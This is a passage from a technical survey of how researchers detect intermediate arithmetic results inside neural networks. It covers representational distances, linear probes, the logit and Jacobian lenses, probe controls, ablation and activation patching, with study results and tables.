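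The digit result makes this alternative more plausible. Copied operands produce the correlation only if the vector for 2 is closer to the vector for 3 than to the vector for 9, and Russin and colleagues had just shown that the networks represent digits this way. They also remark that the operator vectors probably contain the operands as well as the sum, but the distances can't show that the sum is there.

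The comparison with other operators does not show whether the networks evaluate each sub-expression. In (a+b)/c+(d+e)/f, a vector that stores a and b without adding them would still correlate with a+b and not with d+e, as the matched and unmatched correlations require. The control does exclude a vector that reflects only the final answer, or the general size of the numbers in the problem, in the same way at every position. The networks evidently collect information about the right sub-expression at the right operator. This is more structure than a lookup table of whole problems needs, because it requires grouping the numbers that belong together.

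The objection applies less to the vectors at "/". (1+1)/1 and (9+9)/9 both equal 2, although no two problems of this form have operands further apart. Copied operands should therefore predict quotients less well than they predict sums. But the correlations at "/" were higher than those at the plus signs in the numerators, in every template of the form (a+b)/c or built from it. The operands could still explain some of the correlations at "/", depending on which problems are in the sample, especially the many in which c is 1.

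A better test would compare pairs whose operands are equally far apart. For example, (1,5) and (4,2) are 4.24 apart, as are (1,2) and (4,5), but only (1,5) and (4,2) have the same sum. If the network's vectors are closer for (1,5) and (4,2) than for (1,2) and (4,5), simple copying of the operands can't explain the difference.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) generalize this correction in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They compared image-recognition networks, where similar pictures tend to produce similar vectors in the early layers whatever the network has learned. Two networks whose parameters they had scrambled with random noise received a similarity score of 0.99, while two trained networks received 0.95. To correct for this, they estimate how much of each distance between vectors the distance between inputs can explain, subtract that part,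 and compare what is left. This lowered the scores to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained ones. For arithmetic, one could subtract the part that the distance between the operands explains and check whether the remainder still follows the sums. The correction assumes a linear relationship between the two distances, so it could leave some of the operands' influence in the remainder.

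### Why a weak correlation may hide a result

The intermediate result can be present even when the correlation is low, because distances depend on everything in a vector, and the sum may be a small part of it. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, measured this effect. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, to evaluate expressions such as ((6+2)-(3+7)), keeping only the last digit of each result. The first bracket gives 8, the second gives 0, and the answer is 8. They then trained a simple model to predict the answer from the network's final hidden state. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.97, so the answer could be recovered almost perfectly from the hidden state. The distance correlation for the same hidden states was only 0.62.

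Compared with this, a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 at an operator looks stronger. Chrupała and Alishahi also ran both methods on an untrained network and got 0.01 for the value of the expression each time, so the 0.62 was due to training. But even without training, the network's hidden states let a simple model predict how deeply an expression was nested, with a correlation of 0.80. Russin and colleagues report no untrained baseline, which would have shown how much of their correlations came from the design of the network and the choice of problems.

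Easily computed features can also dominate the distances. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes two networks that both compute whether a sum is odd or even. By the distance measure, each is more similar to a network that computes only simple linear features than to the other. In an arithmetic network, the digits are simpler features than a product such as b\*c, so the low correlations at "\*" in a+b\*c could mean either that the product is missing or that the digits hide it by dominating the distances.

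The form of the representation also affects the distances between vectors. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) give an example with four artificial neurons that together represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and the four preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Turning all four preferred directions by 45 degrees leaves the represented direction just as easy to read from the neurons, but raises the similarity between the vectors for two perpendicular directions from 0 to 0.5. Two codes can therefore be equally useful to the rest of a network and still have different patterns of distances. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Readout* that two codes can also have the same distances but lie along different directions, which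 matters when comparing how a model represents numbers in different tasks.

### Distances in a network that adds binary numbers

Maltoni and Ferrara used distances to study a single operation in the small encoder-decoder transformer they had trained on binary addition and multiplication. They considered two ways the model might add. It could work through the columns and carry, as a calculator chip does, which takes a table with only eight rows, one for each combination of two binary digits and a carry. Or, as they suspected, it could convert the digits into quantities, estimate the sum as a smooth function of those quantities, and convert the estimate back into digits. They call this second method encoding-regression-decoding, after regression, the statistical term for fitting a function to numerical data.

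To choose between the two, they left different regions out of the training data, each containing a quarter of all possible problems. One region consisted of problems whose written digits were similar, and the other of all problems in which both numbers lay between 32 and 95. If the network estimates quantities, it should be less accurate on the second region, because it has no training examples of similar size there. This table gives its accuracy on the omitted problems.

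| Omitted problems | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in their written digits | 100% | 97.5% |
| Similar in value | 93.7% | 94.3% |

A smaller decoder-only transformer showed the effect more strongly. It scored 100% and 99.9% on the problems with similar digits, but only 82.0% and 80.6% on those with similar values. Column-by-column addition doesn't predict this drop, because the training data still contained every case of two digits and a carry in every column, even with combinations of the numbers from 32 to 95 left out. However, the larger network solved more than 90% of the omitted problems, so its estimates must have stayed fairly accurate even at some distance from the nearest examples.

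Maltoni and Ferrara then compared the hidden vectors for the 128 problems in which a number is added to itself or multiplied by itself. They joined the hidden states at all positions in a layer into one long vector and measured the distance between these vectors for every pair of problems. They compared these distances with the number of binary digits in which the written results differ, and with the numerical difference between the results. For multiplication, they also compared them with the distances between the numbers being multiplied. These comparisons use Pearson correlation, which is calculated from the distances themselves rather than their ranks.

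| Decoder layer | Sum: digits | Sum: value | Product: digits | Product: value | Number multiplied: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .964 | .246 | .674 | .399 | .530 |
| 2 | .815 | .740 | .421 | .378 | .561 |
| 3 | .610 | .889 | .295 | .430 | .620 |
| 4 | .745 | .729 | .301 | .498 | .651 |
| 5 | .805 | .625 | .395 | .541 | .607 |
| 6 | .962 | .450 | .683 | .546 | .489 |

For addition, the decoder's vectors resemble the written digits in the first and last layers, and the quantity in the third. Encoding, regression and decoding would produce this sequence. The encoder seems to contribute little. Its vectors resemble the written digits throughout, and the network still learned addition after Maltoni and Ferrara removed the encoder's intermediate attention and MLP layers, although it took 60 passes through the data instead of 39. Russin and colleagues found intermediate results in an encoder,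 so where a network does its arithmetic evidently varies.

The operand problem is extreme here because adding a number to itself always gives twice the operand, so the differences between sums are exactly proportional to the differences between operands. The 0.889 in layer 3 would be the same if the vectors contained only the operand. It shows that the network represents quantities at this layer, but not that it has added them. The decoder also receives the answer digits it has already written, and could get some of the quantity from those.

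Multiplication makes the two possibilities slightly easier to tell apart, because squares grow faster than the numbers themselves. In the first five decoder layers, the distances correlate more strongly with the number being multiplied than with the product. In the sixth, they correlate more strongly with the product (0.546 against 0.489). The correlations also don't clearly rise and fall as they do in addition. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that the network approximates multiplication by joining several straight-line estimates, each valid for a limited range of numbers. Jumps between these estimates would distort the distances, so a weak correlation is again hard to interpret.

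A correlation doesn't show that the network uses a quantity, so Maltoni and Ferrara also intervened. They fitted a linear model that predicted the sum from the vectors in decoder layer 3, with a typical error of 0.28, and then removed the directions that this model used. The network's accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 0.13%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. This shows that the network depends on the information in those directions, but that information could still be the operands. A vector that stores two numbers in a linear form has a direction that corresponds to their sum, whether or not an earlier layer has added them.

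Another of their results is harder to explain by estimation. The network writes its answers with the lowest digit first, and when Maltoni and Ferrara reversed this order, both operations took far longer to learn. Column-by-column addition would easily explain this, because each digit depends only on its own column and the carry from lower columns. The order should matter less if the network first estimates the whole sum as a quantity. Maltoni and Ferrara reply that the network can estimate each digit separately, using the digits it has already written to help with the next. This brings their account somewhat closer to the column method they had contrasted it with.

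## Decoding intermediate results from hidden states

To test whether a hidden state contains a particular number, such as the 12 in (7+5)/3, researchers can try to decode it, which means recovering it from the hidden state alone. They use either a probe, a simple model trained to predict the number, or the logit lens, which applies the network's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The distance between two hidden vectors can't show whether the number is present, because it depends on everything in them.

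### Linear probes

To build a probe for a+b in (a+b)/c, a researcher runs the network on many such problems, records the hidden state h at one layer and position, and notes the true sum z each time. A linear probe predicts the sum as

ẑ = w·h + k

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and k is a constant. The researcher chooses w and k to minimise the total squared error on a training set of problems, while the network itself stays fixed. The usual score is

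R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of the true sums. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

A probe's score is informative only on problems the probe was not trained on. Russin and colleagues had about 200 problems per template and hidden states of 512 numbers. A linear probe on those states would have 513 parameters, enough to fit all 200 sums exactly even if they were randomly shuffled.

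A linear probe can score well on new problems even if the hidden state only holds copies of the operands, because the probe can add a and b itself by giving them the same weight. If both are digits from 1 to 9, it can also predict a\*b with an R² of 0.88, because 5a+5b−25 is a fair approximation to the product.

Some quantities are harder for a linear probe to get from copied operands. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes to look for the steps of column addition. In each column, the two digits and the incoming carry add up to r. The digit to write down is r mod 10, and the next carry is 1 if r is at least 10. The probes are linear classifiers, which score each possible value and choose the one with the highest score. Such a classifier could get the carry from copied operands, because it only has to check whether their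 sum passes a threshold. It could not get the written digit if the operands are stored as plain magnitudes. For example, 1+4 and 9+6 both end in 5, so a linear classifier that gets both right must also answer 5 for the pair halfway between them, 5+5, which ends in 0.

Researchers keep probes simple so that the probes don't do the arithmetic themselves, but a simple probe may miss a number stored in an unexpected form. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) found no clear advantage for two-layer probes over linear ones, which suggested that the models store numbers roughly along a line. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) disputes this. It tested probes on the input vectors for the integers from 0 to 999, using numbers left out of the probes' training. A probe built from sines and cosines consistently did better than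 the linear probe from the earlier work.

The difference can be very large. If a state stores a number n from 0 to 99 only as sin(2πn/10) and cos(2πn/10), those two values determine the last digit exactly, but the best linear prediction of n from them has an R² below 0.01. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extends the comparison to hidden states in every layer of six models, and treats a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on how accurately the model represents a number.

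### The logit lens

At the end of a transformer, an output matrix W converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the network applies before its output layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each token's score is the dot product of its row in W with the rescaled state. If the lens gives the token "12" a high probability halfway through computing (7+5)/3, the hidden state points in a direction that would make the network write 12 if it stopped there.

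The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using GPT-2. Decoding the earliest layers often produced nonsense, but by the middle layers the highest-scoring token was often a sensible guess at the next word. The method isn't guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, making the lens's output unintelligible. nostalgebraist's explanation for why GPT-2 doesn't do this is that each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the coordinates tend to stay the same from layer to layer.

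A probe can read a value along any direction, whereas the lens can read it only along the directions that the output layer uses. Suppose a hidden state has three entries, and the rows of W for "4" and "12" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the network stores the value of 7+5 in the third entry, the state might be (2, 0, 12). If we ignore the rescaling, the lens gives "4" a score of 2 and "12" a score of 0, and both scores would be the same if the third entry were 15. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) returns exactly 12.

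On the other hand, the lens isn't trained on the correct sums, so it can't learn to add copied operands as a probe can. A state that merely contains 7 and 5 wouldn't be expected to favour the token "12". When the lens shows an intermediate result, it therefore gives better evidence than a probe that the network computed that result, but not that the network later used it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) pairs its lens readings with interventions for that reason.

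### Which running values does a network keep?

Probes can also help decide between two procedures if the procedures require different values at the same moment. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, developed this approach on recurrent networks and called their probes diagnostic classifiers. The networks read fully bracketed sums of integers from −10 to 10, such as (5−((2−3)+7)), one symbol at a time. The type they probed has a single hidden state of 15 numbers, which it updates after each symbol.

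One way to evaluate such an expression is to work out each bracket separately. In this recursive procedure, the network has to store the 5 when a new bracket opens, work out the bracket, and then subtract the result from 5. The alternative is a cumulative procedure, which keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It doesn't need to store earlier results, but it must track which minus signs apply. In this example, the minus before the bracket turns the 2 into −2, the −3 into +3 and the +7 into −7.

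| Just read | Recursive: current value | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| last bracket | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |

Both columns contain 6 and −1, but at different times, so finding a 6 somewhere in the network would not show which procedure the network uses. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the whole sequence of values for each procedure. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 for the cumulative procedure and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe predicted whether the cumulative procedure would add or subtract the next number, with 93% accuracy on expressions of this length.

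The cumulative probes did well when the brackets were nested on the left, as in (((a−b)−c)−d), and poorly when they were nested on the right, as in (a−(b−(c−d))). If the network followed the cumulative procedure, we would expect the opposite, if anything, because only brackets nested on the left require recalling an earlier sign. The decoded values also changed a little at every symbol, whereas the true running total changes only at numbers. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly follows the cumulative procedure and takes in each number more gradually.

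The result complicates the choice between composition and lookup. The network gave fairly accurate answers to unseen expressions, including some longer than any in its training data, so it had not stored them whole. But the cumulative procedure never computes a bracket's value separately, so a researcher who probed only for bracket values would have found a poor match and could easily have mistaken it for evidence of lookup.

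### Two-step tasks in language models

Khandelwal and Pavlick's study relies mainly on the logit lens, and it found a visible intermediate value in some two-step tasks but not others. Each of its 18 tasks has the form g(f(x)), where f applies to x and g to the result. In (x+10)\*2, f adds 10 and g doubles, so 699 becomes 709 and then 1418. Other tasks ask for the capital of the country that contains a landmark, or for a word spelled backwards without its last letter. The prompt shows ten solved examples followed by a new x. It usually doesn't name the two steps, because that might push the model towards composing them.

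Khandelwal and Pavlick first measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets the whole problem wrong when it can compute both f(x) from x and g(f(x)) from f(x) separately. The table shows combined results for four of the tasks, including (x+100)\*2, with 100 problems from each. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B) | 72% |
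| Llama 3 (405B) | 39% |
| OLMo 2 (1B) | 74% |
| OLMo 2 (32B) | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with written reasoning | 18% |

Larger models have smaller gaps, but the improvement slows as size increases, and Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. Writing out the reasoning helped o4-mini much more than it helped DeepSeek-R1. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the best current ones.

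Part of the gap may arise because the model has to infer a rule such as (x+100)\*2 from ten numerical examples. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

The gap also doesn't show which strategy a model uses, because either could produce it. Lookup fails when the model hasn't stored an answer for the combination, and composition may fail because the first step finishes with too few layers left for the second.

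#### Looking for the intermediate value

To see how models get their correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 (3B) at every layer. They kept only the problems for which the model could do every step, and in the main analysis only the 12 tasks with at least ten fully correct answers, which excluded (x mod 20)\*2. At each layer they scored the intermediate value by the reciprocal of its rank among all tokens in the vocabulary, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1. They took the best score across the relevant token positions. The lens scores only single tokens, so for values that span several tokens they looked for the first one.

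Some tasks have two possible intermediate values. For example, (x+10)\*2 equals 2x+20, so for x = 699 a model could compute either 709 or 1398 on the way to the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for both values and measured how compositional the processing was by the highest score either one reached in any layer. For 82% of correctly solved problems, this measure was either below 0.1, meaning that neither value ranked in the top ten in any layer, or at least 0.5, meaning that one of them ranked first or second in some layer.

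The trace differed between (x+10)\*2 and (x+100)\*2, and it could also vary within a single task. Individual (x+100)\*2 problems were spread fairly evenly between weak and strong traces, while nearly every problem that asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite showed a strong trace. A model may therefore handle two problems of the same form differently, and an average over an arithmetic task can hide this.

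Across the 12 tasks, the strength of the intermediate value's trace accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). With so few tasks, a relationship this weak could easily be chance. In the other four models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The intermediate value also often appeared when the final answer was wrong. When Khandelwal and Pavlick combined all the tasks, the trace looked clearer for correct answers, but they attribute this to the mix of tasks, because the difference didn't generally hold within individual tasks.

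#### The link to embedding geometry

The arrangement of the model's input and output vectors predicted the trace much better. Every token has an input vector, which the model uses when it reads the token, and an output vector, which is the token's row in W. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector v to the input vector of x gives approximately the output vector of the answer, whatever x is:

input(x) + v ≈ output(g(f(x)))

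Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated a single shift, v, from 100 examples of each task and measured how well it worked on the rest. The better the shift fitted a task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate value (r² = 0.65). In the other four models, r² was between 0.61 and 0.75. They suggest that a model treats a combination as a single step if training has already arranged the vectors so that one shift works, and otherwise composes the steps.

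This explanation fits facts about the world more naturally than arithmetic. On an ordinary number line, no single shift turns every x into 2x+20, because 1 has to move by 21 and 100 by 120. But doubling is a shift on a logarithmic scale, so how well the explanation fits arithmetic depends largely on how the model arranges its numbers. Only three of the 12 tasks are arithmetic, too few to show whether the relationship holds for arithmetic alone.

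#### A second decoder and an intervention

Because the lens can only detect certain directions, Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with another decoder, the token identity patchscope. They gave the model a prompt in which random words each appear twice, which sets it up to repeat whatever comes next. They then inserted the hidden state at the end of this prompt and read off the token the model predicted as the repeat. This method decodes the state using the model's remaining layers as well as its output matrix. The two decoders gave broadly similar results about which tasks had intermediate values, but the link to embedding geometry was much weaker with the patchscope (r² = 0.30).

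They also tested whether the model uses the decoded values, by moving a hidden state from one problem into another. Suppose the model is finding the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus" and receives a state from a run in which it was finding the German word for the opposite of "philosophical". If that state carries the intermediate value, "practical", and the model uses it, the answer should move towards the Spanish word for "practical". On average, moving a state lowered the score of the original answer by 0.95 and raised the score of the predicted new answer (here, the Spanish word for "practical") by 0.20. It also raised the score of the other run's answer (here, the German word for "practical") by 0.24, so the state carried more than the intermediate value. The effects were smaller for questions about companies and their products, and larger where the lens had found an intermediate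 value than where it had not.

The arithmetic test was less successful. If a state from (699+10)\*2 carries an intermediate value based on 699, moving it into a problem of the form (x+100)\*2 should push the answer towards (699+100)\*2 = 1598. Instead, the transplants mainly pushed it towards the original problem's answer, 1418 in this example. The state may already have contained that final answer. For the arithmetic tasks, the study therefore shows that intermediate values are sometimes visible, but not that the model uses them.

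### What a missing signal means

Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that their methods decode only some of what a model represents. If no intermediate value can be decoded, the model may not have one, because it uses lookup or a direct route such as 2x+20. Or it may have one at a position or in a form that the decoder misses.

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024) gave models chains of small sums and made them answer immediately. In one example, E=8, D=E−5, C=D+2, B=C+5 and A=B−1, so the values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9, and the model has to give A. For each layer, Yu trained linear probes to read every value from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The models were Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, and a smaller Mistral model that other researchers had trained to solve problems without writing out the steps.

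In Mistral, the values became decodable one after another in successive layers, as expected if the model used the compositional strategy. On the longest chains, Mistral ran out of layers before reaching the end of the chain. In Qwen, the probes could decode the first value and the answer but hardly any of the values between them, although Qwen answered correctly far more often than Mistral. Yu also tested both models with the equations in reverse order.

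| Length of chain | Qwen: original order | Qwen: reversed | Mistral: original order | Mistral: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 78.2% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 31.9% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% |

Yu infers that Qwen may have guessed the answers from experience instead of calculating step by step. But Qwen could have computed D as it read the equation for D, then C at the next equation, and so on, so that the last token needed only the final result. Probes at the last token would then miss the intermediate values. Reversing the equations prevents this, because A=B−1 comes first, before B can be computed. Qwen's accuracy on the longest chains fell from 65.2% to 14.9% in the reversed order, which is consistent with this explanation. However, an unfamiliar order might also lower the accuracy of a model that relies on experience, so probes at the earlier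 equations would be a better test.

A value can also be at the right position but outside the directions that the lens reads. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the word "plasma" and later called for it again. GPT-2 repeated the word correctly, but "plasma" ranked low at that position until the last layers, so the model must have kept the word in some form that the lens didn't show. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

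Juan and colleagues found that a hidden state can carry a number that the logit lens doesn't show. They studied Google's Gemma 4 12B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. In a late layer, they found 22 directions that control the answer to a sum or difference just before the model writes the first digit. Nine of these line up with the output vectors for the digits, and the other 13 have no effect on the digits' scores. For a problem whose answer is 52, the lens should therefore favour "5" and not show the 2. But the 13 directions carried the full number. When Juan and colleagues replaced that part of the state with the corresponding part for 57, the model still wrote 5 first, and across such pairs the second digit then followed the replacement in 77.6% of cases. These numbers are final answers, but the lens could presumably miss an intermediate result in the same way.

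#### Correcting the lens

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that models may represent the same feature differently from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for these differences with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. That training goal is a drawback for finding intermediate results. In (7+5)/3, the final output is 4, so the training doesn't require the map to preserve the 12.

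Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the answer, and proposes another correction, the Jacobian lens:

p = softmax(W norm(Jh))

The matrix J describes how a small change to the hidden state at a given layer affects the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the ordinary logit lens. Averaging over many texts is meant to show what a hidden state generally makes the model likely to write, now or later, and not only what the model is about to write in one context.

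Anthropic applied this lens to Claude Opus 4.5 as it answered (4+17)\*2+7. The intermediate values, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, were absent in roughly the first third of the network. 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through, 42 ranked first about 8% further on, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the calculation. In another test, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to work out 3²−2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although neither number belonged in the copied text.

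The improved lens still leaves some missing signals unexplained. Anthropic also swapped one concept's direction for another's to see whether the model's answers changed to match. The swaps worked well for countries but poorly for number words, which appeared only weakly in the lens. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the part of its representations that the lens picks out, or may represent them within that part but in directions that don't match the number tokens.

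Failure to decode a value is more informative if the same decoder finds comparable values elsewhere in the same model. In Llama 3 (3B), the lens showed the intermediate value more clearly for one of (x+10)\*2 and (x+100)\*2 than for the other, so its failure on the other task can't be explained by a general inability to decode numbers in that model. The model may still store the missing value differently in that task, and a probe trained on the task's hidden states could check for this.

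## Testing whether a decoded result is used

If a probe recovers 12 from a network solving (7+5)/3, then 12 can be worked out from the hidden states, but the network may not have computed it, and later layers may not use it. Controls on the probe help test whether the network computed it. To settle whether later layers use it, researchers change the hidden state and check what happens to the answer.

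### Controls for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. Their probes used hidden states from ELMo, an older language model, to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag, the same at each occurrence, and trained the probe to predict those tags. Because the tags were random, the probe had to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

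A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8% right, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe could apparently have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cautions that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe has found the property or something correlated with it.

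The same control for a sum would replace a+b with a random number for each pair of operands. It would detect a probe that memorizes pairs, but not one that adds operands the network has only copied. Such a probe would predict the sums perfectly, while its R² on random labels for the 81 pairs of digits would average about 0.025, so selectivity would be very high even though the network had added nothing. Copied operands also distort distance correlations.

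A control score also depends on the network. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe got 74.48% of random labels right, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that the hidden states themselves may make the random labels easier to learn, so the control score may not be due to the probe alone.

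Random labels are more useful as a control when they are designed to test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

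Another control is to run the probe on an untrained network. Layers with random weights scramble their input but usually don't erase it, so a probe may still recover a good deal of information from them. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. The probe was barely more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained network, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points against 20.6. This suggests that it relied less on recognising individual words when run on the second layer.

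The third control predicts the quantity from the raw inputs, without the network. A linear model does this perfectly for a sum but less well for a quotient, so the baseline is more useful for quotients.

### Ablation

None of these controls shows that the network uses a number, because the network runs in the ordinary way throughout. Ablation removes something and measures the damage. If w is a vector of length 1 along the direction that a probe uses, the researcher replaces the hidden state h with

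h′ = h − (w·h)w

which sets the state's component along w to zero and leaves the rest alone. Researchers can also block attention from one position to another, or delete the output of a whole layer. A comparison with random directions shows whether the damage is specific to w.

If removing part of a model's internal state lowers accuracy, that part may have carried the intermediate result. It may instead have carried the operands, or the altered state may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still have used the result, because other components may have compensated for the removal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that components that normally do nothing can take over when another component fails.

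### Swapping one sum for another

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one problem and stores part of a hidden state, then runs the network on a second problem and replaces the corresponding part with the stored one. This at least ensures that the new value is one the network itself produces.

Suppose a network solves (2+3)\*4, which is 20, and (1+6)\*2, which is 14, and its hidden state at each closing bracket holds the value of the bracketed sum. A researcher copies this state from the second problem into the first, replacing the 5 with a 7. If the network uses the sum, it should then compute 7\*4 and answer 28, which is the answer to neither original problem.

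If the network still answers 20, it probably doesn't use the state, or it can get the same information another way, such as by attending to the original 2 and 3. An answer of 14 would mean that the transplant had carried over the other problem's final answer, as seems to have happened in Khandelwal and Pavlick's arithmetic tests. In a decoder, a state taken at the closing bracket can't contain that answer, because the multiplier comes later. Some other number, such as 23, would suggest that the transplant had disrupted the calculation more generally.

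This comparison with a predicted answer makes the patch an interchange intervention, although many researchers use the two names for the same operation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) is an early source for the idea. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, here "add, then multiply", and makes the same replacement in the algorithm as in the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, describes each pair of matching outputs as evidence for the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs match. A good test set needs many pairs like the one above. Swapping in the sum from (1+4)\*2 would be useless because the predicted answer would still be 20.

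Even an answer of 28 doesn't prove that the network uses a sum stored at the closing bracket, because the state there may hold the 1 and the 6 separately. Later layers could then get 28 by adding them and multiplying by 4, or by looking up (1+6)\*4 in a table of whole problems. To check, the researcher can try to swap only the first operand of (2+3)\*4, changing the 2 to a 1. If some part of the state encodes that operand alone, swapping that part should make the network answer (1+3)\*4 = 16, which would mean that the state still holds the operands separately. If the state holds only the sum, no such part exists.

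*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) found an example of this loophole. Under interchange interventions, parts of the hidden states behaved perfectly like the answer to whether one word's meaning entails another's, but closer analysis showed that they separated into representations of the two individual words. In a second task, judging whether two items were equal, the representation did not separate in this way.

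### A network that makes intermediates decodable but doesn't send them on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied both kinds of test to the same arithmetic network. It receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

y = ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The half-brackets round down, and "mod B" takes the remainder after division by B. For example, 255 in base 12 has the digits 1, 9 and 3, because 255 = 1×144 + 9×12 + 3. Position 0 is the last digit, so the digit at D = 1 is 9. The formula gives 9 as well, because 255/12¹ is 21.25, which rounds down to 21, and dividing 21 by 12 leaves a remainder of 9.

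Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer decoder-only transformers from different random starting points, with N from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The test problems used pairs of N and B that had not appeared in training. The networks answered an average of 99.83% of them exactly, so they had not stored whole problems.

Linear probes decoded every step of the formula. At the token for D, they recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient, both before and after rounding, with an R² of 0.96. They recovered the final answer with an R² of 0.94 late in the network, at an output position. The table compares these scores with those of a linear model that received only N, B and D.

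| Quantity | Best probe (R²) | Raw inputs (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/Bᴰ | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N/Bᴰ, rounded down | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The probes look impressive compared with the raw-input control, but less so compared with probes on the untrained network. Those could already recover much of the intermediate quantities, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed 98% of the gap between the initial score and a perfect score for Bᴰ, but at most about 33% for the quotients. A control task would also have been useful here, because a probe might have memorized a value for each combination of B and D. The probing data contained only ten bases, so Bᴰ took few distinct values, and shuffled cross-validation put the same combinations in both the training and test folds.

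#### What the output positions receive

The D token comes just before the output positions, where the network produces its two-digit answer. If the network computed the quotient at the D token, the quotient would have to reach the output positions through attention. Darade and Thorat first blocked this route at different layers, numbered 0 to 9.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
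| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| All | 32.06% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

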